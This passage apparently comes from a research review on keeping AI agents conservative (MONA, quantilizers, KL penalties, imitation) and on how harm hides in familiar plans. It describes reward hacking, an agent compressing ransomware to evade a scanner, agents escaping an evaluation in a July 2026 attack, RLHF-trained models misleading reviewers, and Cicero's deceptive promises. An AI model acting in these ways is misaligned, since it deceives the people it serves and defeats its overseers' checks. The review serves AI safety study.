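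Developers could also combine the methods by showing the overseer the direct consequences of a single answer, such as whether the television meets the customer's needs, and using foresight for anything later. The chatbot would find it harder to lie about the television and would still have no incentive to start a scheme whose reward came months later. But the direct consequences would have to be ones the chatbot couldn't manipulate, and developers would have to decide which consequences count as direct.

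## What staying familiar costs in performance

Keeping an agent's plans familiar has a competitiveness cost, which is the performance developers give up, or the extra expense they take on, compared with unrestricted training. The agent may never find good strategies that people wouldn't have produced or endorsed. Overseers may have to spend time judging its steps. Some agents stop and ask for help, or refuse to act, when a situation is new to them. If the competitiveness cost is high, developers who worry about competitors will be tempted to leave the restrictions out.

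### Good strategies the agent never finds

Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will earn less reward than one trained with ordinary RL "almost by definition", because only ordinary RL maximises the total. But that total is the proxy reward, and in their coding task the agents that earned less of it wrote better programs. When the proxy is poor, an agent can earn less of it without doing worse at anything the designers care about.

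In their simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues trained some agents directly on the true reward, which allows a rough estimate of how much performance a divergence penalty gives up. The available improvement is the difference between those agents' performance and the base policy's. With the best penalty, the agent achieved about 84% of this improvement in the traffic task and 86% in the blood glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The penalty prevented the damage caused by pursuing the proxy alone. In the pandemic task it also kept the agent from nearly all the good policies, though designers with only a proxy would not have known how to reach them anyway.

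MONA should lose less performance than methods that stay close to what people do, because people can often judge a plan they could not have thought of. On Filan's podcast, Lindner says that when he supervises students, he often reads research proposals that he thinks are great but would never have come up with himself. He expects that an agent trained on such judgements could become a much better researcher than he is. He claims only that it could be good enough for work such as automating alignment research, not that it would match an agent trained on outcomes with a well-specified reward.

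Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this kind of oversight would also allow many of the surprising moves found by Go programs. The programs overturned much of what players believed about openings. One of these opening moves may look bad to a person, but they can often see why it works after following the likely replies for about ten moves, in a game that typically lasts around 200. An overseer who can explore a little way ahead would therefore approve some moves they would reject at a glance, though perhaps still not Move 37.

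He proposes an experiment to measure the loss. Researchers would train a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program about as strong as a good amateur, and see how far the new program surpassed its overseer. Because winning at Go is exactly what the designers want, any shortfall against ordinary RL would be a true loss of performance, and the experiment would not test safety.

Filan also guesses that quantilizers would perform better than MONA, and that most other conservative methods would perform worse. Lindner doubts the ranking is fixed. A designer can make a quantilizer less conservative by lowering q, and a MONA agent less conservative by lengthening its horizon, so the comparison depends on the settings. Lindner would like to see someone test it.

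### Human-like play in board games

Older experiments with games measured both strength and human-likeness. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started with networks that imitated human players in chess and Go. Such networks play worse than the experts they copy, apparently because they don't look ahead as strong players do. The researchers added a search over future moves, with a setting for how strongly the search favored the imitator's choices.

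Compared with plain imitation, a moderate pull toward human play made the programs both stronger and more human-like. In chess, the network trained on players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves by itself and 54.3% with search. Its accuracy fell to 52.4% when the researchers weakened the pull further. With some settings, the programs won more than 90% of games against the plain imitator and still predicted people's moves better than it did. But programs that learn without human games are stronger than any person, and these experiments don't show that a human-like program could match them.

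In Diplomacy, human-like play can help an agent win. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and a player usually needs others' support to advance. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. An agent that has only played copies of itself may learn conventions that no human player shares.

Jacob and colleagues added a KL penalty to a search algorithm for this game, to keep it close to an imitator. They tested each version over 700 games against six copies of the imitator. With a strong penalty, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human moves.

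Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a similar penalty during self-play training as well. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Scores in a game add up to 100%, so an average player gets about 14%.

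| Agent | How it was trained | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | To beat an imitator of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA's training method had earlier produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to cooperate with.

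Starting from human play was not enough to close this gap, because self-play drifted away from human conventions when nothing penalized the drift. In matches among AI agents, a version of DORA that began as an imitator and then trained without a penalty scored 15%, while the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%.

These results make conservatism look better than it is in one respect, however. While planning, Diplodocus assumes that players differ in how closely they follow human habits, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with a very weak penalty for departing from those habits. Much of its advantage probably comes from predicting other people well rather than from restricting itself. Such predictions help an agent that has to work with people even if its own plans aren't limited. An agent searching for a new catalyst has nobody's conventions to follow, so it would gain less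 from a human reference and might lose more.

### Human-like driving

Driving also depends on other people's expectations. An agent rewarded only for reaching its destination without a crash might drive on the wrong side of the road or squeeze through gaps that alarm other road users. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars by self-play, with a small penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human drivers. That model had learned from only 30 minutes of recorded driving.

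On the training scenarios, the penalty brought the cars' paths about 60% closer to those of the human drivers, and about 1% fewer cars reached their goal. The researchers then placed a single trained car among recordings of human drivers in 10,000 new scenarios. With the penalty, the car collided in 14.65% of scenarios, compared with 27.3% without it, and reached its goal in 76.3%, compared with 67.4%. The imitator alone reached its goal in 44%.

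The demonstrations were poor. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time, compared with about 2–4% for the trained agents on the training scenarios. With a light enough penalty, the reward can correct some of the reference's mistakes.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea with far more simulated experience, about 60 years of driving. The table shows how cars performed among recorded human drivers in new scenarios. A car scores 1 if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

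| Training | Human data | Average score | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | None | 0.967 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 0.941 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 0.654 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds without lowering the score, but the cars left the road more than twice as often, which isn't apparent from the score. With ten minutes of data, the model of human driving was bad, and using it in the penalty gave a lower score than using no penalty, even though at-fault collisions fell.

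The recorded drivers in both papers can't react to the agent. A real driver might brake to avoid a crash or swerve because of something the agent did, so these rates are only a rough guide to behaviour on the road.

Both papers also calculate KL divergence with the human model's distribution first, the reverse of the usual penalty for language models. An agent that does something no person would do 10% of the time, and otherwise copies people exactly, then has a divergence of only about 0.1 nats, whereas in the usual direction its divergence would be infinite. The driving results therefore show that a penalty can encourage human conventions with little loss of performance, but not that this holds for a penalty strict enough to exclude rare, dangerous actions.

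### The penalty in reasoning training

Several developers of language models have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave it out of *DAPO*, a widely used training recipe, because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) also drops it, and adds that running a second copy of the model to calculate it takes too much computation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty mainly guards against errors in a learned reward model, and that there is less need for it with a rule that checks the final answer, because such a rule doesn't become less accurate on unusual text.

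The last argument is sound for a mathematics problem with a known answer but much weaker for an agent that writes software, where the rule checks only whether some tests pass. As a compromise, NVIDIA's researchers kept the penalty but reset its reference model when progress stalled.

How much a strict divergence penalty would reduce performance depends on whether RL teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more. Yue, Chen and colleagues conclude that RL mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning that the base models could already produce.

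Critics dispute how the result was measured and whether it generalizes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) points out that a base model with many attempts can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. The trained models kept their lead when only answers with correct reasoning counted. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer and reports that it solved some kinds of problems on which the base model failed however many attempts it was given.

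This dispute matters for how much divergence reasoning training requires. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a policy that always solves it, and otherwise changes nothing, has a KL divergence from the base model of ln 256, or about 5.5 nats. If the base model would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, the divergence is about 28 nats. So if Yue and colleagues are right, developers could in principle get most of the benefit of reasoning training with a modest KL divergence. In practice, training also changes tone, length and wording, which adds divergence without improving the answers.

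Even in the case where staying close to the base model sacrifices less performance, it would offer little protection from rare disasters. A divergence budget of 5.5 nats allows an agent to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 45%. And if the critics are right, the largest gains come where the penalty limits performance most. This fits Sullivan and Koller's finding that their models' language drifted when the models learned tasks that the base model couldn't do. All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they can't show how much those systems gained by moving away from their base models.

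### The overseer's time

MONA replaces information from outcomes with an overseer's judgements, and Lindner says this approval feedback takes a lot of resources to produce. But he says the training calculation may be simpler, and agents may discover good first steps sooner because the overseer rewards them immediately. Some of the experiments showed this faster discovery, but he doesn't think anyone has settled how efficient MONA is overall.

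Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours, and the developers divide it into 96 steps, each representing ten minutes of that person's work. If an overseer needs two minutes to judge each step, judging one attempt takes 3.2 hours. Judging 10,000 attempts for training would take 32,000 hours, about a year's work for 16 people.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

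| Arrangement | Judgements per attempt | Overseer's time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute steps, two minutes each | 96 | 3.2 hours |
| Ten-minute steps, five minutes each | 96 | 8 hours |
| One-hour steps, ten minutes each | 16 | 2.7 hours |
| Ten-minute steps, two minutes each, one step in 20 judged | about 5 | about 10 minutes |

Lengthening the steps saves little judging time if a longer step also takes longer to judge, and it gives the agent more room for a single-step hack. Judging a random sample of steps saves far more. MONA treats each step as a separate episode, so developers can train only on the judged steps. They would have to discard the others completely, because the agent would otherwise learn from those steps' immediate rewards alone, with no foresight. The agent would need more attempts to learn the same amount, but these would use computer time instead of people's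 time.

A learned approver would further reduce the human time needed. People could judge 5,000 steps in about 167 hours and train a model to imitate their judgements, though the model might miss hacks that its examples didn't cover. Farquhar and colleagues used a language model as the overseer in their coding and loan tasks, so their results don't measure how much human time MONA needs.

Overseers need to judge the agent's steps only during training. Farquhar and colleagues note that an overseer can therefore take much longer over a judgement than would be practical while the agent is in use. A team could spend a week deciding whether one step in a research project was promising. After training, the agent would choose such steps without consulting anyone.

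### Waiting for an answer

By contrast, an agent that asks for help keeps losing time after deployment, because the questions continue. The pessimistic imitator in the restaurant example asked the demonstrator what to do in 1.5% of its steps. At that rate, a 96-step task would contain 1.4 questions on average, and about 77% of such tasks would have at least one, if the questions came independently. If each answer took half an hour to arrive, the average delay would be about 43 minutes per task. A question asked on a Friday evening might hold up the work until Monday.

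The average also doesn't show when the agent asks its questions, which is mostly early in training and in unfamiliar situations. A bookkeeping agent would rarely ask about an ordinary invoice, but it might ask constantly during a merger, when its employer most wants help. Methods that return no answer when several models disagree have a similar drawback, because they leave the user to do what is likely to be the hardest part of the work.

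Some of these interruptions would be useful even if hidden harm weren't a concern, because a person may know something the agent doesn't. Only the questions that turn out to be unnecessary reduce performance, and a toy example can't show how large a share of questions that would be in an office.

### Would developers adopt MONA?

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought those agents were too weak, and the stakes of using them too low, to justify losing good strategies. In their view, developers should first improve their monitoring and correct any reward hacking they found.

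One illustration of this advice is an agent trained to make money through a computer. The agent unexpectedly starts sending emails that carry ransomware, but a basic scan of outgoing code catches the ransomware, and the developers can change the reward. If they instead train the agent by ordinary RL to avoid setting off the scanner, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, because it wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

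To correct hacks as they appear, developers must notice them, find a change that stops the behaviour without ruining the agent, and be able to switch the agent off and replace it before it does serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues expect these conditions to fail as systems improve, especially if models become able to copy themselves to other computers. They also think MONA may already be necessary for some current systems, if developers can't tolerate even a low rate of some disguised failure and don't trust their monitor to catch every case.

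Sceptics doubt that research on MONA will affect what developers do. If training on distant outcomes caused noticeable failures, they argue, developers would shorten the agent's horizon without being told, because the fix is fairly obvious. If the failures went unnoticed, developers would see only the lost performance and would refuse to accept it. Some sceptics also think that hidden long-term hacking is unlikely in the AI systems that will first speed up safety research. They would rather put resources into using weaker models where possible, or into "control", safeguards that should work even if a model tries to cause harm.

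Supporters reply that developers can measure the benefit of avoiding a hack without recognising the hack itself. Suppose ordinary RL teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks, which makes its programs run faster. The programs fail later, and the company attributes the failures to the difficulty of anticipating everything. An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn the habit, and the company notices that far fewer bugs trace back to that agent's code. The company then has a commercial reason to switch to MONA, although it never identified the original problem.

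This reply addresses failures that the sceptics' argument leaves out, those that are neither obvious nor completely hidden. Many failures are probably visible only as a slightly higher rate of trouble. But the reply works only for harms that eventually show up in something the company measures. A hack that permanently inflated the measurements would give the company no reason to switch, and Farquhar and colleagues worry most about this kind.

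Supporters also argue that developers who wait for a crisis before trying MONA will find it disappointing. The largest open question is how to provide approval so that the agent performs well, and a first attempt will probably go badly. This is a good reason to experiment early, but it also means nobody can yet tell developers how much performance they would lose by using MONA. Lindner says the project hoped for a really realistic demonstration and didn't achieve one. He accepts that nobody who wanted a better coding agent would train it the way they did in their experiment.

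### What the July 2026 attack changes

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 weakens one premise of the advice against using MONA, that current agents are too weak to do much damage. It has less effect on the other premise, that people will detect reward hacking and be able to correct it before it causes a catastrophe, because people did find out about this attack and could easily see that it was wrong.

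MONA could have helped prevent the attack only if earlier training had taught the agents to get around obstacles for the sake of a later reward. The attack does resemble a multi-step hack, because it took many steps and breaking out was useful mainly for what the agents could do next. But it happened during an evaluation, when developers normally measure a model without training it further, and MONA changes only what training rewards.

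Even then, much would have depended on the overseer. In a cybersecurity exercise, the agent is supposed to scan servers and try stolen passwords. An overseer who judged such steps one at a time would probably have approved them, unless they could tell from the record that the server belonged to someone outside the exercise. Stronger isolation and a monitor that could stop the agents immediately would have addressed the failure more directly.

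The attack is therefore a better argument for containment than for MONA. It also can't show how common hidden multi-step hacks are, because we only learn about the ones that somebody discovers. A better test would be to train two coding agents on the same realistic work, one with MONA and one with ordinary RL, and count the faults that other engineers find in their code a year later.

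## How harm can sit inside a familiar-looking plan

A plan can do harm even if it looks ordinary or an overseer approves it. People make harmful plans themselves, and harmless plans can become harmful when they are combined or carried out on a larger scale. Each kind of conservatism prevents some of these harms but not others.

### Harmful plans that people already make

Accountants sometimes hide losses, and builders sometimes skip inspections. An AI that imitates people copies these habits, and an agent that favours high-scoring plans may exaggerate them, because such shortcuts save time and money.

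Suppose 1 in 10,000 plans in the base distribution is harmful, and half of the harmful ones score in the top 1%. Out of a million plans, 100 are harmful, and 50 of those are among the 10,000 with the best scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, which picks at random from the top 1%, picks a harmful plan 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as people do. Over 1,000 independent choices, it is more than 99% likely to pick at least one harmful plan, compared with about 9.5% for an imitator.

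The 1/q bound would allow a hundredfold rise here. The actual rise depends on how well the harmful plans score.

| Harmful plans that score in the top 1% | Harmful share of the quantilizer's choices | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 100 times as often |
| Half | 0.5% | 50 times as often |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Equally often |
| None | 0% | Never |

So quantilizing is safer than imitation if harmful plans tend to score badly, and more dangerous if they tend to score well. A divergence penalty has a similar effect. If every harmful plan scores 1 point more than the other plans and β is 0.2, the agent picks a harmful plan about 1.5% of the time.

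MONA can do better, because an overseer can reject a bad plan even if it is common. But overseers may follow the same bad practice themselves. For example, a site manager who has skipped inspections for 20 years will probably approve a plan that skips another.

Developers can also remove harmful plans from the demonstrations. If reviewers find 90% of them, the harmful share of the quantilizer's choices falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. The plans they miss will probably be the ones that look best, so more than half of those may score in the top 1%. Even if all of them do, the share rises only to 0.1%. Filtering is therefore worthwhile, although it can't remove harms that reviewers don't recognise.

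### Ordinary steps that add up

Suppose a care home's finance manager cuts the night staff from three to two. The rota manager moves the most experienced nurse to the day shift. The maintenance team postpones repairing a call bell until the next quarter, and the night staff stop making their 3 a.m. round on a wing that has been quiet for months. A reviewer might reasonably accept any one of these decisions, but together they mean that a resident who falls at midnight may lie on the floor until morning.

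If one home in ten makes each of the four decisions, independently of the others, one in 10,000 makes all four. An agent that runs a home and earns rewards for saving money might make each decision nine times in ten. Each decision is then only nine times as likely as before, but all four occur together 66% of the time, which is 6,561 times as often. This can happen without the agent aiming to harm residents, as long as its score leaves out falls.

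As with the ten-step fraud, limits on the whole episode work much better than limits on each step. The agent's four changes add up to about 7 nats of divergence. A KL budget of 1 nat for the episode would allow the dangerous combination at most about 16% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chose once among whole policies would produce it at most once in 1,000 attempts.

MONA doesn't solve the problem either. Each decision saves money immediately, so none depends on a later reward, and the combination isn't a multi-step reward hack.

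The overseer can reduce this risk by reading the record of earlier decisions before judging a new one. An overseer who had read the first three decisions could see, when judging the fourth, that nobody would hear a resident fall. But in a real institution, the four decisions might be in four managers' files. And if an agent made thousands of decisions a day, the overseer would have to realise which four belonged together.

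### Many copies working quickly

A pharmacist who hears that a storm is coming may sensibly order an extra week's supply of insulin. If copies of one AI agent order for 5,000 pharmacies and all place this order within a minute, the wholesalers may run out. Each copy has done exactly what a careful pharmacist would do, so its divergence from the trusted policy is zero.

Copies of a model also share mistakes. If 1,000 loan officers each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will misread it, and the others' decisions will make the mistake easy to spot. If 1,000 copies of one model do the same job, there is a 1% chance that all of them misread it. The average number of misreadings is ten in both cases, but only the copies could wrongly reject every applicant in the country.

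A limit on each copy's divergence cannot detect this, because each copy alone has a divergence of zero. Together, the 1,000 copies diverge by about 56 nats from 1,000 people who decide independently. Small divergences also add up across independent copies, as they do across the tokens of one episode. A developer worried about the combined effect should therefore set one divergence budget for all the copies.

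Speed weakens the checks that make human mistakes tolerable. A clerk who misapplies a rule may handle 200 claims in the week before the first complaint arrives. An agent that handles 200 claims a minute would get through about two million in that time.

A familiar plan can also become unsafe when conditions change. Burning stubble after the harvest may be routine in a wet year and reckless in a drought, but a model trained only on wet years might recommend it in both. The pessimistic imitator might ask for help if at least one of its credible models distinguishes drought from wet years.

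A MONA overseer who sees one pharmacy's order may approve it without knowing that 4,999 other copies of the AI are proposing the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each step. For a group of copies, that limit should cover everything they can do together before a person could stop them.

Developers can show the overseer the combined order, try out new behaviour on a few copies first, and limit how many copies act at once. These precautions reduce some of the speed that makes AI agents useful, but they are needed only where the copies' effects combine. If 5,000 copies each translate a different novel, there is much less reason to slow them down.

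### Small changes in wording

Suppose a contract says that a supplier "shall" replace faulty parts. Changing "shall" to "may" could remove the obligation while leaving thousands of other words untouched. If the base policy writes "may" 30% of the time at that point, an agent that always writes "may" there adds only about 1.2 nats of divergence.

The cap on a quantilizer doesn't help much, because the change makes "may" only 3.3 times as likely, which any q of 0.3 or less would allow. An imitator is safer if it has learned when lawyers choose each word, because it doesn't change the wording to get a higher score.

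MONA removes the agent's incentive to write the wrong word if the benefit comes later, such as when the supplier refuses to replace a part next year. The agent might still write it by accident, or because it makes the contract look better to the overseer. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the tone of a summary was enough to change a decision.

As a precaution, people can draft a standard contract and let the agent change only marked parts. A lawyer can then concentrate on the few words that determine who pays for what. This works when people know in advance which words matter, which is hard to know in a computer program because almost any line might matter.

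### Persuading the overseer

An overseer may approve a step they don't fully understand because the agent makes a good case for it. This is a single-step hack, so MONA doesn't prevent it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead reviewers. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the reviewers checked code.

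They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether the work came from before or after the RL training.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
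| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't merely reflect a change in which ones it got wrong. After training, the question-answering model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its evidence, some of it invented, was more convincing.

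Lack of effort doesn't explain the programming result. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed rewards were mainly responsible.

The reviewers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before training. A MONA overseer could spend a week on one step and consult experts. The experiment therefore shows that training can exploit hurried reviewers, but not how well careful reviewers would resist.

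In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive newer models are when instructed to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with the changes after a chat about a non-political topic.

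The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours researching them, and competed for cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

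Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide quickly. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests limiting how much an agent can write to its overseer and how quickly, although the agent would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

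Checking the agent's claims before the overseer reads them would probably help more. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. The AI's advantage over people was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so expert overseers may be somewhat harder to mislead.

None of these participants was overseeing an AI, and political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less in training, because developers may use an overseer's approval to update the model long before the overseer reconsiders.

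Imitation is the least vulnerable to misleading persuasion of human evaluators, since nobody has to approve the agent's choices. Quantilizers and agents with divergence penalties are vulnerable if their scores come from human ratings, as they often do. People often write persuasive arguments for wrong conclusions, so keeping an agent close to human writing won't rule such arguments out.

### Cicero's promises

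Cicero, an AI program from Meta, plays the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate privately before revealing their moves together. It plans moves, and a language model trained on human games writes messages to match them. Its developers tried to make it honest by training it on a "truthful" selection of messages and by having its messages reflect the moves it expected to make. They described it as "largely honest and helpful".

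Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute this in *AI Deception* (2023), based on records of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, then explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

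Cicero also once went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A person could have written the same message truthfully, so imitating human messages can produce a lie just because the sender isn't human.

Cicero's developers, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online question session, wrote that Cicero sometimes changes its mind about its moves but doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Park and colleagues, whose critique apparently came later, argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before making its promise to England.

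The order of the messages strongly favours the critics' reading, but to be certain we would need to know which moves Cicero was planning when it wrote each message. If its plan switched from attack to defence and back, every message could have matched its plan at the time. England would have been deceived either way. A check that compares each message only with the current plan would miss this kind of betrayal, because the harm comes from the combination of messages and moves.

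These cases show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers used software to look for messages in which the sender promised a move they didn't make. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

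Only about half of the messages the software flagged were real broken promises, and it missed vaguer betrayals, such as an alliance that a player never meant to honour. Still, the results don't suggest that Cicero broke promises more often than people did. That is roughly what one would hope for from a model of human play, but it falls short of honesty. An agent that negotiates real contracts should keep its word more often than a Diplomacy player does.

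The players' suspicions were a poor guide to which messages were lies. They thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew they were playing against an AI and often recognised it, which may have made them more suspicious. They were no better at judging each other, since only five of the 162 messages they suspected from other people were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies.

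A better check might consider what each side stands to gain. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals likely to be deceptive. This is easier in Diplomacy than in most real negotiations because territory in the game gives a clear measure of gains and losses.

### Aims that training did not reward

Cicero's betrayals served the goal its developers had given it, which was to win. A model might also have aims that its current training never rewarded.

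Suppose a purchasing agent has come to prefer one supplier. It makes 100 purchases, and each time the same two suppliers offer equally good terms. People would choose each supplier half the time, but the agent always chooses its favourite. An overseer could defend each purchase on its own, but by the hundredth the other supplier may have gone out of business.

MONA has no effect here, because the overseer gives both choices the same approval. A KL budget works better, because always choosing the same supplier adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per purchase, which comes to about 69 nats over the 100 purchases. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could make only about 14 of the choices certain. A quantilizer that chose once among whole policies, with q = 0.01, could make only about six choices certain.

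But these limits work only if the base policy doesn't share the preference. If the base policy is an earlier copy of the agent that already had the preference, favouring the supplier adds no divergence, and the penalty helps preserve the habit. The limits may also fail if they apply only during training and the model behaves differently afterwards.

Developers could instead compare the agent's purchases with records of people's purchases. Counting contracts by supplier would show that one supplier had won all 100, but somebody has to think of doing that count. Conservatism can still make a hidden aim less dangerous by limiting the agent to steps that people would take or approve. The agent then usually advances its aim more slowly, which gives people more time to notice a pattern, unless many copies of the agent share the aim.
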